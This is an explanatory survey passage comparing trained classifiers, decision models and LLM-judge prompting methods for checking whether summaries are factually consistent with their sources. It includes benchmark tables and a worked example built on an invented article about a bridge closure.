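Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B applies the same approach to a model about nine times as large. Bespoke Labs, the company that released it, again used only about 35,000 examples, a mixture of ANLI and synthetic data. Tamber and colleagues compared it with older checkers by giving each one whole summaries. These are the balanced accuracies:

| Checker | Parameters | Older systems' summaries (AggreFact) | LLM summaries of news (RAGTruth) | LLM summaries of meetings (TofuEval) |
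|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueTeacher | 11B | 77.6 | 61.6 | 57.4 |
| AlignScore-large | 355M | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 |
| HHEM-2.1-open | 110M | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa version) | 355M | 74.2 | 66.3 | 54.4 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 |

Bespoke-MiniCheck is only 2.3 points ahead of TrueTeacher on older systems' summaries, but 18 and 21 points ahead on LLM summaries. The training data may explain part of this, because TrueTeacher learned from the errors of small T5 models. But the small MiniCheck learned from synthetic data similar to Bespoke-MiniCheck's and did little better than chance on the meetings, so the data alone can't explain Bespoke-MiniCheck's lead.

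The small MiniCheck model did poorly partly because it was checking whole summaries. When Tamber and colleagues had Llama 3.3 split each summary into separate claims, the model's score on the meetings rose from 54.4% to 67.6%, and it improved on the other two sets as well. Bespoke-MiniCheck, the 7B model, got worse on all three sets with separate claims, falling from 79.4% to 73.3% on RAGTruth. Splitting summaries first is probably worthwhile with the small MiniCheck models, but the 7B model seems to do better with whole summaries.

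*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes two later checkers that continue MiniCheck's line of work. FactCG, from 2025, trains on claims built from a graph of the people, things and relations in a document, so checking a claim means following several links. IBM's Granite Guardian is a broader safety model that checks support for a claim alongside other risks. In November 2026 a version of FactCG still had the best score of any published model on the leaderboard's CNN/DailyMail summaries, at 70.1%, while the six models with the highest overall averages scored between 63.9% and 67.8%. But that set contains only 57 unsupported claims, and FactCG's lead amounts to about three of them.

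### Writing a rationale first

The checkers described so far all output a score with no explanation. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to write a short rationale before its verdict. They started with 30,400 human-labelled claims from LLM-AggreFact's development split, which is set aside for tuning. GPT-4o-mini wrote step-by-step reasoning and a verdict for each claim, and the researchers kept the 24,100 examples in which its verdict matched the human label.

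ThinknCheck reached 78.1% on the test split, slightly above Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's 77.4%. The same model trained to give only the verdict reached 57.5%. Prompting the original Gemma model to reason step by step, without further training, lowered its score from 55.7% to 51.4%, so a small model apparently has to learn to reason about this task before reasoning helps.

ThinknCheck's 20.6-point gain from writing a rationale probably overstates the rationale's value, because the verdict-only version looks suspiciously weak. The 355-million-parameter MiniCheck models also write no rationale, yet they scored above 72% on the ten-dataset edition of the benchmark. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, ThinknCheck's verdict-only version scored 21.7%. A score that far below chance suggests a problem with training the model or extracting its answers, beyond any lack of reasoning.

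ThinknCheck's small lead over Bespoke-MiniCheck also comes from a comparison that is not quite fair. ThinknCheck trained on claims from the same datasets as the test claims, which the MiniCheck recipe deliberately avoids. SciFact is a better comparison because it was new to both models. ThinknCheck scored 64.7% on it, and Bespoke-MiniCheck scored exactly 50%.

Rao and colleagues sorted ThinknCheck's outputs into ten equal groups by rationale length and found the highest accuracy in the middle groups. The model accepted too many unsupported claims when its rationales were shortest, often because a claim shared words with the document, and rejected too many supported claims when they were longest. Rao and colleagues caution that length may not cause these differences, because harder claims tend to draw longer rationales.

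They also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for the right format and the right verdict. This lowered the score to 74.2% when applied after the training on rationales. The model had become more likely to accept any claim that reused the document's phrases.

Arithmetic remained difficult for these checkers. Rao and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into documents, each with one correct and one incorrect claim. ThinknCheck was right on 52.2% of the claims and Bespoke-MiniCheck on 51.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. A version of ThinknCheck trained partly on 398 such claims reached 61.0%. Checkers of this type may therefore be unable to verify a summary that adds up figures from its source or calculates a percentage from them.

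### Decision models

In the autumn of 2026 several companies released decision models, which answer typed questions with a choice and a probability rather than text. Most descriptions of how they work come from the companies that make them. The start-up TypeSafe AI launched its model, Jev, in September. By early November, the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard included the decision models Clef from the internet company Cloudflare, Decider from the search company Perplexity, d1-ultra from Liquid AI and Nimble from Bespoke Labs. Microsoft also has one, as Smith (2026) reported in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*.

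Jev's input consists of the text or data to judge, which TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to Jev calls the state, and one or more questions. Each question must ask Jev to pick an option from a list, give a score on a scale, or say whether a statement is true. Jev answers every question separately. In an example recorded in Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), the state was a customer's complaint about failed payouts. Jev chose "billing" as the team to handle it, with a probability of 0.97, and put the probability that the customer wanted a refund at 0.07.

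To check a summary with Jev, a developer puts the document and a claim into the state and offers two options, supported and not supported. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested Jev this way on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. TypeSafe AI advises users to ask only what a knowledgeable person could judge in a few seconds and to split anything harder into several questions. This approach suits a single sentence whose evidence is in one place better than a claim that draws on distant parts of a long report.

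Do Rosario and Atef distinguish three situations in which a checker's user might want a probability. A decision model like Jev returns a native probability as part of its answer. With some LLMs, a developer can calculate one from the probabilities that the model gives to the words "yes" and "no". TrueTeacher's score, the probability of writing "1", is of this second kind. Other LLMs provide neither. OpenAI's interface for GPT-6 Astra, the LLM that they compared with Jev, doesn't return word probabilities, so a user can only ask the model to state its confidence in words, which Do Rosario and Atef don't treat as a probability.

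Jev's native probabilities may not be accurate. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026), TypeSafe AI's founder, attributes them to a method he calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. Calibrated means that answers given a probability of 0.9 should be right nine times in ten. He also writes that Jev "can't hallucinate", which is true only in the narrow sense that it can't write an invented sentence or choose an option outside the list. It can still call an unsupported claim supported.

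Outsiders have little evidence for testing such statements. As of 20 September, TypeSafe AI had published no model card (the usual description of how a model was made and what its limits are), no weights and no public benchmark scores, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026). The company does acknowledge in its documentation that Jev can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic. Those are serious gaps in a summary checker, because wrong dates and figures are common errors in summaries.

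Bespoke Labs has disclosed more about its model Nimble. The model card for an earlier version, *Bespoke-Nimble-9B-v3*, describes it as an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for the general LLM Qwen3.5-9B. The card doesn't specify the training data, but users can download the model, and Ollama (2026) offers Nimble through its software for running models on personal computers. The software company Baseten likewise built its decision models bison-1 and groundhog-1 by further training Google's Gemma 4, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Baseten Launches Bison-1 and Groundhog-1*.

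These were the top five published averages on LLM-AggreFact in mid-November, as Hobbs and Hinson recorded them:

| Decision model | Maker | Parameters | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 27B | 79.5 |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 27B | 79.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 27B | 78.7 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe AI | not given | 78.7 |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | not given | 78.5 |

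These five models score within one point of each other, which is too close for their order to mean much. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell a checker that uses decision models, calculated a 95% interval about two points wide for their own system on the same test. All five models are also only one or two points above Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a classifier from 2024. The benchmark's labels are public, so no one can rule out that a model on the leaderboard was trained on them, as Hobbs and Hinson point out. This risk is hardest to assess for models whose makers don't name their training data.

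Decision models have features of both trained classifiers and LLM judges. Like classifiers, they return a label and a score, and Nimble and Baseten's models are LLMs that their makers have retrained to do this. But they are trained to make decisions in general, so the user still has to explain what counts as supported, as with an LLM judge. A classifier such as MiniCheck has learned what counts as supported from its training labels, and the user can't change that definition with an instruction.

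Do Rosario and Atef therefore had to give Jev and GPT-6 Astra equivalent instructions. Before publication, they found they had told Jev to reject claims with wrong names but had left this out of GPT-6 Astra's prompt. Wrong names are a large share of the errors in some of the datasets, so the omission favoured Jev. They corrected the prompt and reran GPT-6 Astra.

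## How is an LLM prompted to judge a summary?

Developers can ask an LLM judge for a verdict on the whole summary, for reasoning followed by a verdict, for a rating, or for a verdict on each claim. The following invented article shows how the results differ.

> Tarnbury's council voted 7 to 4 on Monday to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs. The work will start in March and take about ten weeks. Engineers found cracks last autumn in two of the bridge's six supports. Buses will use Canal Road until the bridge reopens.

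The judge has to check this summary:

> Tarnbury's council has voted to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs. The work will begin in March and last about ten weeks. Engineers had found cracks in six of its supports.

The last sentence is wrong, because only two supports had cracks. The article contains the word "six" next to "supports", so a judge that relies on shared wording could easily miss the error. The judge's answers below are also invented and assume that it detects the error.

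### One verdict on the whole summary

Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, wrote a prompt that other researchers still use. They ask the model whether the summary is consistent with the article, and define consistency as "all information in the summary is supported by the article". They then give the two texts and request a yes or no answer. For the bridge summary, the answer is "no". The user can't tell from that answer whether one number is wrong or the whole summary is.

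A second version of the prompt asks the model to explain its reasoning step by step and then answer. The reply might go through the three sentences, include the fact that the article has cracks in two supports and the summary has them in six, and end with "no". An LLM writes its reply one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it, so reasoning that comes first can change the verdict. Luo and colleagues tried both versions with GPT-3.5-Turbo on the six datasets in SummaC. Asking for reasoning raised the average balanced accuracy from 69.5% to 74.0%. The largest gain was 11 points, and accuracy fell slightly on the BBC summaries.

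The model didn't always reason before giving its verdict. In one case, the summary credited Matteo Renzi, then Italy's prime minister, with winning a vote in parliament. The model first called the summary consistent and then gave its reasons, which could only defend the verdict it had already given. Luo and colleagues found that such replies were not rare. A prompt can reduce the problem by requiring the verdict on the last line in a fixed format, which also makes the verdict easier for a program to read.

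The model sometimes replied that a summary was "partially consistent" or "mostly consistent" instead of answering yes or no, and Luo and colleagues counted all such summaries as inconsistent. The bridge summary could naturally be called "mostly consistent", but it still fails under the strict definition.

The judge was lenient even when it reasoned. On five of the six datasets, it accepted more than 95% of the consistent summaries but also many of the inconsistent ones. For example, one article reported that half of a rental company's income came from people on welfare payments. The summary left out "half of", and the model accepted it. When Luo and colleagues showed the model the faulty sentence beside a correct one and asked which was more consistent, it chose the correct one and pointed out the missing proportion. Over 373 such pairs, it chose correctly 85.2% of the time, about as often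 as people did (83.9%). Seeing both versions probably draws attention to the detail that differs, but someone checking a new summary has no correct version to compare it with.

### A rating from 1 to 5

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, ask the judge for a rating instead. The procedure has four steps.

1. The developer describes the task and the quality to rate. For consistency, Microsoft's *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts* words the criterion as a summary containing only statements that the source entails.
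2. The LLM writes its own list of evaluation steps from this description, such as reading the article, comparing the summary with it and assigning a score.
3. The LLM receives the description, its own steps, the article and the summary, and fills in a form with a score from 1 to 5.
4. A program replaces that score with an average of all five possible scores, weighted by how likely the LLM was to write each one.

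The last step addresses two problems that Liu and colleagues noticed. LLMs tend to give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, and on some tasks they give nearly everything the same number. Many summaries therefore tie. The weighted score is

score = Σ p(s) × s

where s runs from 1 to 5 and p(s) is the probability that the model writes s. Suppose that for the bridge summary the probabilities of the scores 1 to 5 are 0.02, 0.08, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15. The plain rating is 4, the most likely score, and the weighted score is 3.63. For a corrected summary the probabilities might be 0, 0, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45. The plain rating is 4 again, but the weighted score is 4.40, so the two summaries no longer tie.

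GPT-4 did not return these probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it for a rating 20 times and estimated each score's probability from its share of the replies. The weighting didn't help much. On the consistency ratings in SummEval, a set of CNN/DailyMail summaries, GPT-4's rank correlation with human raters was 0.507 with weighting and 0.501 without it. Leaving out the self-written steps gave 0.493. The choice of model mattered far more, since GPT-3.5 reached only 0.386 with the full procedure.

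A more basic problem with ratings is that the prompt doesn't specify how much one wrong number should lower the score. A judge could justify a 2 for the bridge summary because a third of its sentences are wrong, or a 4 because only one word in 32 is. Ratings can also lead the judge to score something other than consistency. Luo and colleagues tried a scale from 1 to 10, and the model gave 1 to a one-sentence summary that three experts had each given full marks for consistency. The model's response confirmed that the article contained the fact but gave lack of context as the reason for the low score, although the prompt had asked only about consistency.

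A rating also needs a threshold to serve as a yes-or-no verdict, and requiring a perfect 5 won't work with weighted scores, which almost never reach it. When Liu and colleagues tested for inconsistency alone, on two other sets of summaries, they asked the model whether the summary contained a factual inconsistency, without using a scale. *CheckEval* (2024) replaces the scale with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Across 12 LLMs, the checklists correlated better with human judgements than G-Eval-style ratings did, and agreement between judge models was higher.

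### Claim by claim

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *RAGAS*, use two prompts. They designed them for systems that retrieve passages and answer questions from them, but the same method works on summaries. The first prompt asks an LLM to turn each sentence into one or more short statements. The second supplies the source and the statements, and asks for a brief explanation of each statement and then a yes or no. For the bridge summary the result could be:

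| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Tarnbury's council voted to close the Mill Street bridge. | Yes |
| The closure is for repairs. | Yes |
| The work will begin in March. | Yes |
| The work will last about ten weeks. | Yes |
| Engineers had found cracks in the bridge's supports. | Yes |
| Six supports had cracks. | No |

The RAGAS score is the number of supported claims divided by the total, here 5/6 or 0.83. The alternative is to fail the whole summary if any claim is unsupported, as the strict definition of consistency requires.

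Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) argue in *FActScore* for scoring a text by the fraction of its facts that are supported. They checked biographies written by LLMs against Wikipedia and found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 separate facts on average, and that 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. They write that a "partial support" label would be subjective and that annotators would often disagree about it. Failing every text that contains an error gives a text with one mistake the same score as a text that is mostly wrong.

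Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the fraction. Whether the source supports a fact must be beyond debate, the source must not contradict itself, and every fact must count equally. The last assumption is doubtful for most summaries. A resident of Tarnbury, for example, would probably care more about how many supports are cracked than about the month when work begins. Equal weights also make the score depend on how the LLM splits the text. If it had kept the last two claims together, as "engineers had found cracks in six supports", the score would be 4/5, or 0.80, for the same summary.

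The fraction of supported claims is more useful for comparing summarisers than for deciding whether to publish a summary, since a summary with one serious error among twenty claims still scores 0.95. But if one rejected claim fails the whole summary, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of claims. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail a flawless six-claim summary 17% of the time (1 − 0.97⁶).

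Splitting can also hide an error. Suppose the summary had said that engineers found cracks in two supports after the council's vote. An LLM might split this into "the council voted to close the bridge" and "engineers found cracks in two supports". The article supports both claims, but neither includes the false order of events.

In Es and colleagues' own test, on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to distinguish an answer based on the page from one that ChatGPT had written without it. It agreed with human annotators on 95% of the pairs when it checked the answers claim by claim, 72% when it rated each answer from 0 to 10, and 54% when it picked the better answer. The two kinds of answer were easy to tell apart, and settling ties at random lowered the result for ratings. The advantage of checking claim by claim may disappear with stronger models. In Tamber and colleagues'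 later tests, GPT-4o did better on average when it judged whole summaries than when it used the RAGAS prompt.

Ragas can use Vectara's small classifier HHEM-2.1-open instead of an LLM to check the claims, according to its current documentation, *Faithfulness*. An LLM still splits the text into claims.

### The wording of the rule

Small changes in a prompt can turn a lenient judge into a strict one. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, compared seven prompt templates for judging whether LLM responses, many of them summaries, stick to a supplied document. They tested each on about 400 human-labelled responses with three judge models. These are the rates for GPT-4o on six of the templates, with balanced accuracy calculated from the published error rates:

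| Template | Accurate responses accepted | Inaccurate responses rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, then one verdict | 98.8% | 6.5% | 52.6% |
| A label for each sentence, then one verdict | 96.8% | 12.9% | 54.9% |
| A separate request for each passage of the response | 89.8% | 35.5% | 62.7% |
| A label, reason and quoted evidence for each sentence | 88.4% | 46.8% | 67.6% |
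| The same, with stricter rules | 82.9% | 67.7% | 75.3% |
| The stricter version, plus a second check of each sentence | 60.8% | 82.3% | 71.5% |

Under the stricter rules, the quoted evidence must fully support the sentence, and the judge must be "very strict" and not use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". With this version, all three judge models rejected 13 to 21 percentage points more of the inaccurate responses than with the milder one, and accepted 1 to 6 points fewer of the accurate ones. The templates also differ in a few other ways, including an extra worked example, so the wording of the rules may not explain the whole difference. The sample contained only 50 to 60 inaccurate responses, so a 13-point difference is about eight responses.

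No prompt template suited every judge model. Jacovi and colleagues chose the stricter template for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 35% of the accurate responses when given that template, so a developer who changes the judge model should test the prompt again.

Without the exception for trivial knowledge, hardly any paraphrase would pass. If the bridge summary had described the closure as lasting "much of the spring", the judge would need to know that ten weeks from March fall mostly in spring. Calling Tarnbury "a market town" would be an addition, even if true. Many details fall between these two, and a short instruction can't cover them all.

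Prompts also differ on how much of a claim has to be wrong before it fails. Jacovi and colleagues fail a response for a single unsupported claim, but exempt sentences that assert nothing, such as greetings. Do Rosario and Atef told GPT-6 Astra to reject a claim if any "materially important" part was missing from the evidence, contradicted, exaggerated, or wrong about a number or date. The claim about six cracked supports would fail under either rule. A slightly wrong job title might pass under Do Rosario and Atef's rule if the judge rated the error as immaterial.

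### What else to show the judge

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied the judge's input and kept the rest of the set-up the same. Including the source had the largest effect. On LLM-AggreFact, three judges had balanced accuracies of 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it.

They also counted false complaints, which are errors the judge reported in answers that had none. Telling the judge the answer's requirements reduced these the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. Numbering the source sentences and making the judge cite one for every complaint reduced them from 3.36 to 2.88. Showing the judge the user's question did not help.

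On news articles, giving the judge the source improved its precision (the share of its complaints that are justified), but adding a correct reference summary cancelled 82% of that improvement. This is probably because the judge starts to treat differences from the reference as errors. For example, if a reference summary of the bridge article mentioned the buses on Canal Road, a judge might complain that the other summary left them out.

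The judge needed only the most relevant 11% of the source to find 98% of the errors that it found with the full text, which could make long documents much cheaper to check. The size of these effects may not carry over to other tasks, though. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before running their experiments. They tested 81, and only 32 met the standard they had set.

### How much reasoning, and is there a probability?

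Asking for reasoning helped GPT-3.5-Turbo, but it made almost no difference to FLAN-PaLM when Gekhman and colleagues tried it for TrueTeacher. It lowered the score of the untrained one-billion-parameter model that Rao and colleagues tested. Newer models can reason before they write a visible answer, and some let the developer set how much effort they spend on reasoning.

Do Rosario and Atef ran GPT-6 Astra at low and high effort on the same 495 claims. Its balanced accuracy was 73.8% at low effort and 74.1% at high effort, a difference well within chance. It accepted 14.1% of the unsupported claims at low effort and 13.1% at high effort. However, the model reasoned little at either setting. At low effort it used no reasoning tokens on 407 of the claims, and at high effort it used a median of 21, about one sentence. The prompt also told the model not to write out any reasoning, and Do Rosario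 and Atef didn't test one that invites it, so their result doesn't show that longer reasoning is useless.

Reasoning also makes it harder to get a useful probability. If the judge has just written that the article has two cracked supports and the summary has six, the probability that the next word is "no" will probably be close to 1, even when a second run would have reasoned its way to "yes". Running the whole prompt many times and counting the verdicts, as Liu and colleagues did with ratings, captures this uncertainty. It also works with models such as GPT-6 Astra whose providers don't release word probabilities. But it multiplies the number of requests, and 20 runs can only give a probability in steps of 0.05.

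The score from a claim-by-claim check is the share of claims that passed, so it isn't a probability either. The bridge summary scored 0.83 because five of its six claims passed, but the chance that it is fully consistent could still be close to zero.

### FaithJudge: examples from the same article

A prompt can also contain worked examples, which is called few-shot prompting. General examples do not reliably improve a judge. Luo and colleagues found that results were unstable when they changed the number, order or labels of the examples, so they left examples out of their prompts. Adding two examples to the prompt did not help TrueTeacher's teacher model.

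Tamber and colleagues get much more from examples with FaithJudge. It shows the judge other summaries of the same article, with errors marked by people. Each annotation gives the faulty words, the relevant part of the source and a label. "Unwanted" means the words contradict the article or lack support. "Benign" means the article doesn't contain the information but general knowledge supports it, and "questionable" covers unclear cases.

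FaithJudge was tested on FaithBench, a collection of 75 articles with ten LLM summaries each. The articles were chosen to be difficult, as the ones on which several checkers, including TrueTeacher, disagreed most. To judge one summary, FaithJudge puts the other nine summaries of the same article and their annotations in the prompt. With OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini as the judge, at its high-effort setting, balanced accuracy was 84.0%. The best result without examples was 68.8%, from the same model with one of Jacovi and colleagues' templates.

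The score covers 599 of the 750 summaries, because it excludes those that people had labelled benign or questionable:

| Human label | FaithJudge: consistent | FaithJudge: inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent (203) | 176 | 27 |
| Unwanted (396) | 74 | 322 |

FaithJudge accepted 86.7% of the consistent summaries and caught 81.3% of those with unwanted errors. With more annotated examples, it caught clearly more errors and wrongly flagged only slightly more consistent summaries.

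Even with annotated examples, the judge often disagreed with the annotators about how to label benign additions of outside knowledge. When it could choose "benign" as a third label, it gave that label to only 10 of the 84 summaries that people had labelled benign, and called 51 of the 84 consistent. On nearly the full set, with benign and questionable summaries counted as inconsistent, FaithJudge scored 77.6%, still well above the 65.2% for the same model without examples.

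Results still depend on the judge model. With FaithJudge, GPT-4o scored 79.5%, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored only 60.8%. The examples also helped less on easier material, raising o3-mini's score from 80.3% to 84.9% on the news summaries in RAGTruth, which has responses from six LLMs.

FaithJudge needs annotated summaries of the same article because the annotations show the judge where the difficult details are. Suppose an annotator had read another LLM's summary of the Tarnbury article, marked "all six supports were cracked" as unwanted and pointed to the sentence with "two of the bridge's six supports". A judge given that note would be very unlikely to miss the same mistake in the bridge summary. Different LLMs often misread the same passage, so the summary being judged will fairly regularly repeat a mistake that has already been annotated. Annotated summaries of a football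 report might show the judge how strict to be, but they would contain nothing about the supports. Tamber and colleagues report no test with examples from other articles, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing the article's difficult details and how much from learning the annotators' standard.

This limits FaithJudge to fixed sets of articles. Tamber and colleagues use it for a leaderboard, where each new LLM summarises the same articles, so the annotations can be reused. A newspaper or hospital that summarises new documents every day would first have to pay someone to read each document and mark errors in several summaries of it. The same person could then check the summary the organisation needs in a few more minutes.

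## Which is more accurate on a yes-or-no verdict?

FaithJudge needs annotated summaries of the same article, which most users don't have, so they must choose among checkers that work on new documents. In the main published comparison, large LLM judges are only three or four points more accurate than the best trained classifier on summaries written by LLMs. TrueTeacher is far behind both. Decision models score about the same as a current LLM judge on a mixed benchmark, though they probably do worse on the summaries in that benchmark.

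### Four sets of summaries

Tamber and colleagues tested seven trained classifiers and six LLMs on four sets of human-labelled summaries: those by older systems in AggreFact, and those by LLMs in RAGTruth (news), TofuEval (council meetings) and FaithBench (difficult passages). These are balanced accuracies for whole summaries, with every LLM using the reasoning prompt from Luo and colleagues:

| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
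|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueTeacher (11B) | 77.6 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 53.3 | 62.5 |
| HHEM-2.1-open (110M) | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7B) | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 60.8 | 63.7 | 57.1 | 51.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 72.8 | 67.6 | 69.0 | 53.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 79.2 | 81.3 | 73.6 | 58.8 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 78.4 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 58.3 | 75.3 |
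| o3-mini, high effort | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |

GPT-4o has the best average, 3.9 points above Bespoke-MiniCheck. The LLM judges lead because they are larger. Bespoke-MiniCheck scores 7.8 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and about the same as Llama 3.3, which is ten times as large. A small model trained for the task is therefore the better choice for someone who can't run a large one.

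FaithBench distorts the averages somewhat. Its makers picked articles on which a group of checkers disagreed, and that group included TrueTeacher, HHEM-2.1-open and GPT-4o with this same prompt, but not Bespoke-MiniCheck. This probably lowered those three checkers' scores. Without FaithBench, GPT-4o averages 82.4, Bespoke-MiniCheck 79.4, HHEM-2.1-open 70.1 and TrueTeacher 65.5. The order stays the same, but GPT-4o's lead over Bespoke-MiniCheck shrinks to 3.0 points.

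FaithBench is still useful for seeing how the checkers fail. Tamber and colleagues also report macro F1, another average over the two labels, which depends on the mix of labels as balanced accuracy does not. Together with FaithBench's mix of labels, the two scores reveal roughly how often each checker accepted consistent summaries and rejected faulty ones:

| Checker | Consistent summaries accepted | Summaries with errors rejected |
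|---|---|---|
| TrueTeacher | 94% | 13% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 81% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 28% |

All three missed most of the errors. GPT-4o caught slightly fewer than Bespoke-MiniCheck and scored higher only because it raised fewer false alarms.

### Why TrueTeacher does badly on LLM summaries

TrueTeacher checks older summaries fairly well, scoring only 2.8 points below GPT-4o on AggreFact, but it scores about 24 points below GPT-4o on RAGTruth and TofuEval.

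Part of the apparent decline since 2023 comes from a change of measure, from ROC-AUC to balanced accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues reported an average ROC-AUC of 87.8. If a checker's scores for consistent and inconsistent summaries formed two bell curves of equal width, that would correspond to a balanced accuracy of 79.5% at the best threshold. The 77.6% on AggreFact is close to that, so there may have been no real decline on older summaries. But the same checker, scored in the same way, scores 16 points lower on RAGTruth than on AggreFact, and that drop isn't due to the change of measure.

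The threshold might explain some of that loss, because TrueTeacher errs in opposite directions on different datasets. It accepted nearly everything on FaithBench but seems to have rejected too many summaries of the council meetings, where its macro F1 was only 39.2, far below its balanced accuracy of 57.4%. About a fifth of the sentences in the meetings dataset are unsupported, so most of the summaries are probably consistent. In that case, the two scores are possible only if TrueTeacher rejected nearly all the inconsistent summaries and more than 70% of the consistent ones. A lower threshold would improve its verdicts on the meetings but worsen them on FaithBench. Users could choose a threshold using labelled examples of their own documents, but without ROC-AUC figures for these datasets it is hard to say how much accuracy that would recover.

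Long sources and dialogue are a plausible cause of the rejections on the meetings. TrueTeacher was trained on news articles cut off at 512 tokens. If it receives only the beginning of a transcript, or can't combine the remarks of several speakers, a correct summary will look unsupported. Newer checkers can also do worse on longer documents. Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial decision models on the LLM-AggreFact test set, and the balanced accuracy of the better one fell from 80.2% on documents under 200 words to 74.7% on those of 800 words or more. The mix of datasets differs between the two groups, so length may not explain all of the drop. Length also can't explain TrueTeacher's result on RAGTruth, where the sources are news articles like those it was trained on.

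The remaining explanation is the summaries themselves. TrueTeacher was trained on summaries by T5 models, and AggreFact's summaries come from T5 and its contemporaries. LLM summaries are longer and have less obvious errors, but they aren't harder for every checker. GPT-4o scores 4.7 points higher on RAGTruth than on AggreFact, and Bespoke-MiniCheck scores about the same on both. So TrueTeacher's weakness comes from what it has learned to recognise.

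The T5 examples don't fully explain the drop, because AlignScore's larger version was never trained on them and fell even further, from 72.7% to 52.8%. Summary length doesn't seem to be the main problem either. When Tamber and colleagues had Llama 3.3 split the summaries into single claims, TrueTeacher's score on RAGTruth dropped from 61.6% to 56.5%, and its average over the four sets dropped from 62.5% to 61.7%. This isn't a clean test, however, because single-fact claims are also unlike TrueTeacher's training examples. Most likely, checkers trained mainly on older material miss the subtler errors in LLM summaries, and a badly placed threshold makes their verdicts worse on some documents.

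### How much depends on the prompt

The comparison above uses the prompt that gave GPT-4o its best score. Tamber and colleagues also tried one of Jacovi and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence prompts and the RAGAS prompt. These are the averages over the four datasets:

| Judge | Luo prompt | Jacovi prompt | RAGAS prompt, claim by claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 58.2 | 58.6 | 67.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 65.7 | 60.9 | 65.4 |
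| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 73.2 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 75.3 | 67.4 | 70.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 76.2 | 75.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 77.4 | 76.6 | 73.0 |

For the larger Qwen model, the choice of prompt matters more than the choice between an LLM judge and a trained classifier. The model beats Bespoke-MiniCheck's 73.5% with the Luo prompt but falls six points short with the Jacovi prompt. On the council meetings alone, it scores 83.4% with the Luo prompt and 68.8% with the Jacovi prompt. GPT-4o and o3-mini are the only judges that beat Bespoke-MiniCheck with both whole-summary prompts, and none of the six judges beats it with the RAGAS prompt.

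Trained classifiers don't use prompts, so picking each LLM judge's best prompt after seeing the results also favours the LLMs a little. A developer without labelled summaries can't know which prompt will work best, and should expect accuracy closer to the average of the three columns.

Checking summaries claim by claim helped the weaker checkers and hurt the stronger ones. It raised Llama 3.1's score by more than nine points and lowered GPT-4o's by about four. The larger version of AlignScore gained 6.9 points and the small MiniCheck also improved, while Bespoke-MiniCheck got worse. A strong checker can apparently keep track of a whole summary, and splitting the summary removes some of the context it would have used.

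### The leaderboard in late 2026

When the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard opened in 2024, a trained classifier, Bespoke-MiniCheck, ranked first with an average of 77.4%, just above Claude 3.5 Sonnet (77.2%) and GPT-4o (75.9%). By mid-November 2026, decision models held the top six places.

Four of the leaderboard's eleven datasets consist entirely of summaries, and five hold answers to questions or the reasoning behind them. Averaging the two groups separately, without WiCE's Wikipedia claims or RAGTruth's mixture of texts, gives these results from the dataset scores that Hobbs and Hinson recorded:

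| Decision model | All eleven | Four summary sets | Five answer sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max (27B) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 78.9 |
| Clef (27B) | 79.0 | 74.9 | 79.4 |
| Decider v1.2 (27B) | 78.7 | 74.0 | 78.8 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 75.2 | 78.8 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 74.0 | 79.1 |
| nimble-v4 (9B) | 77.8 | 74.6 | 76.6 |

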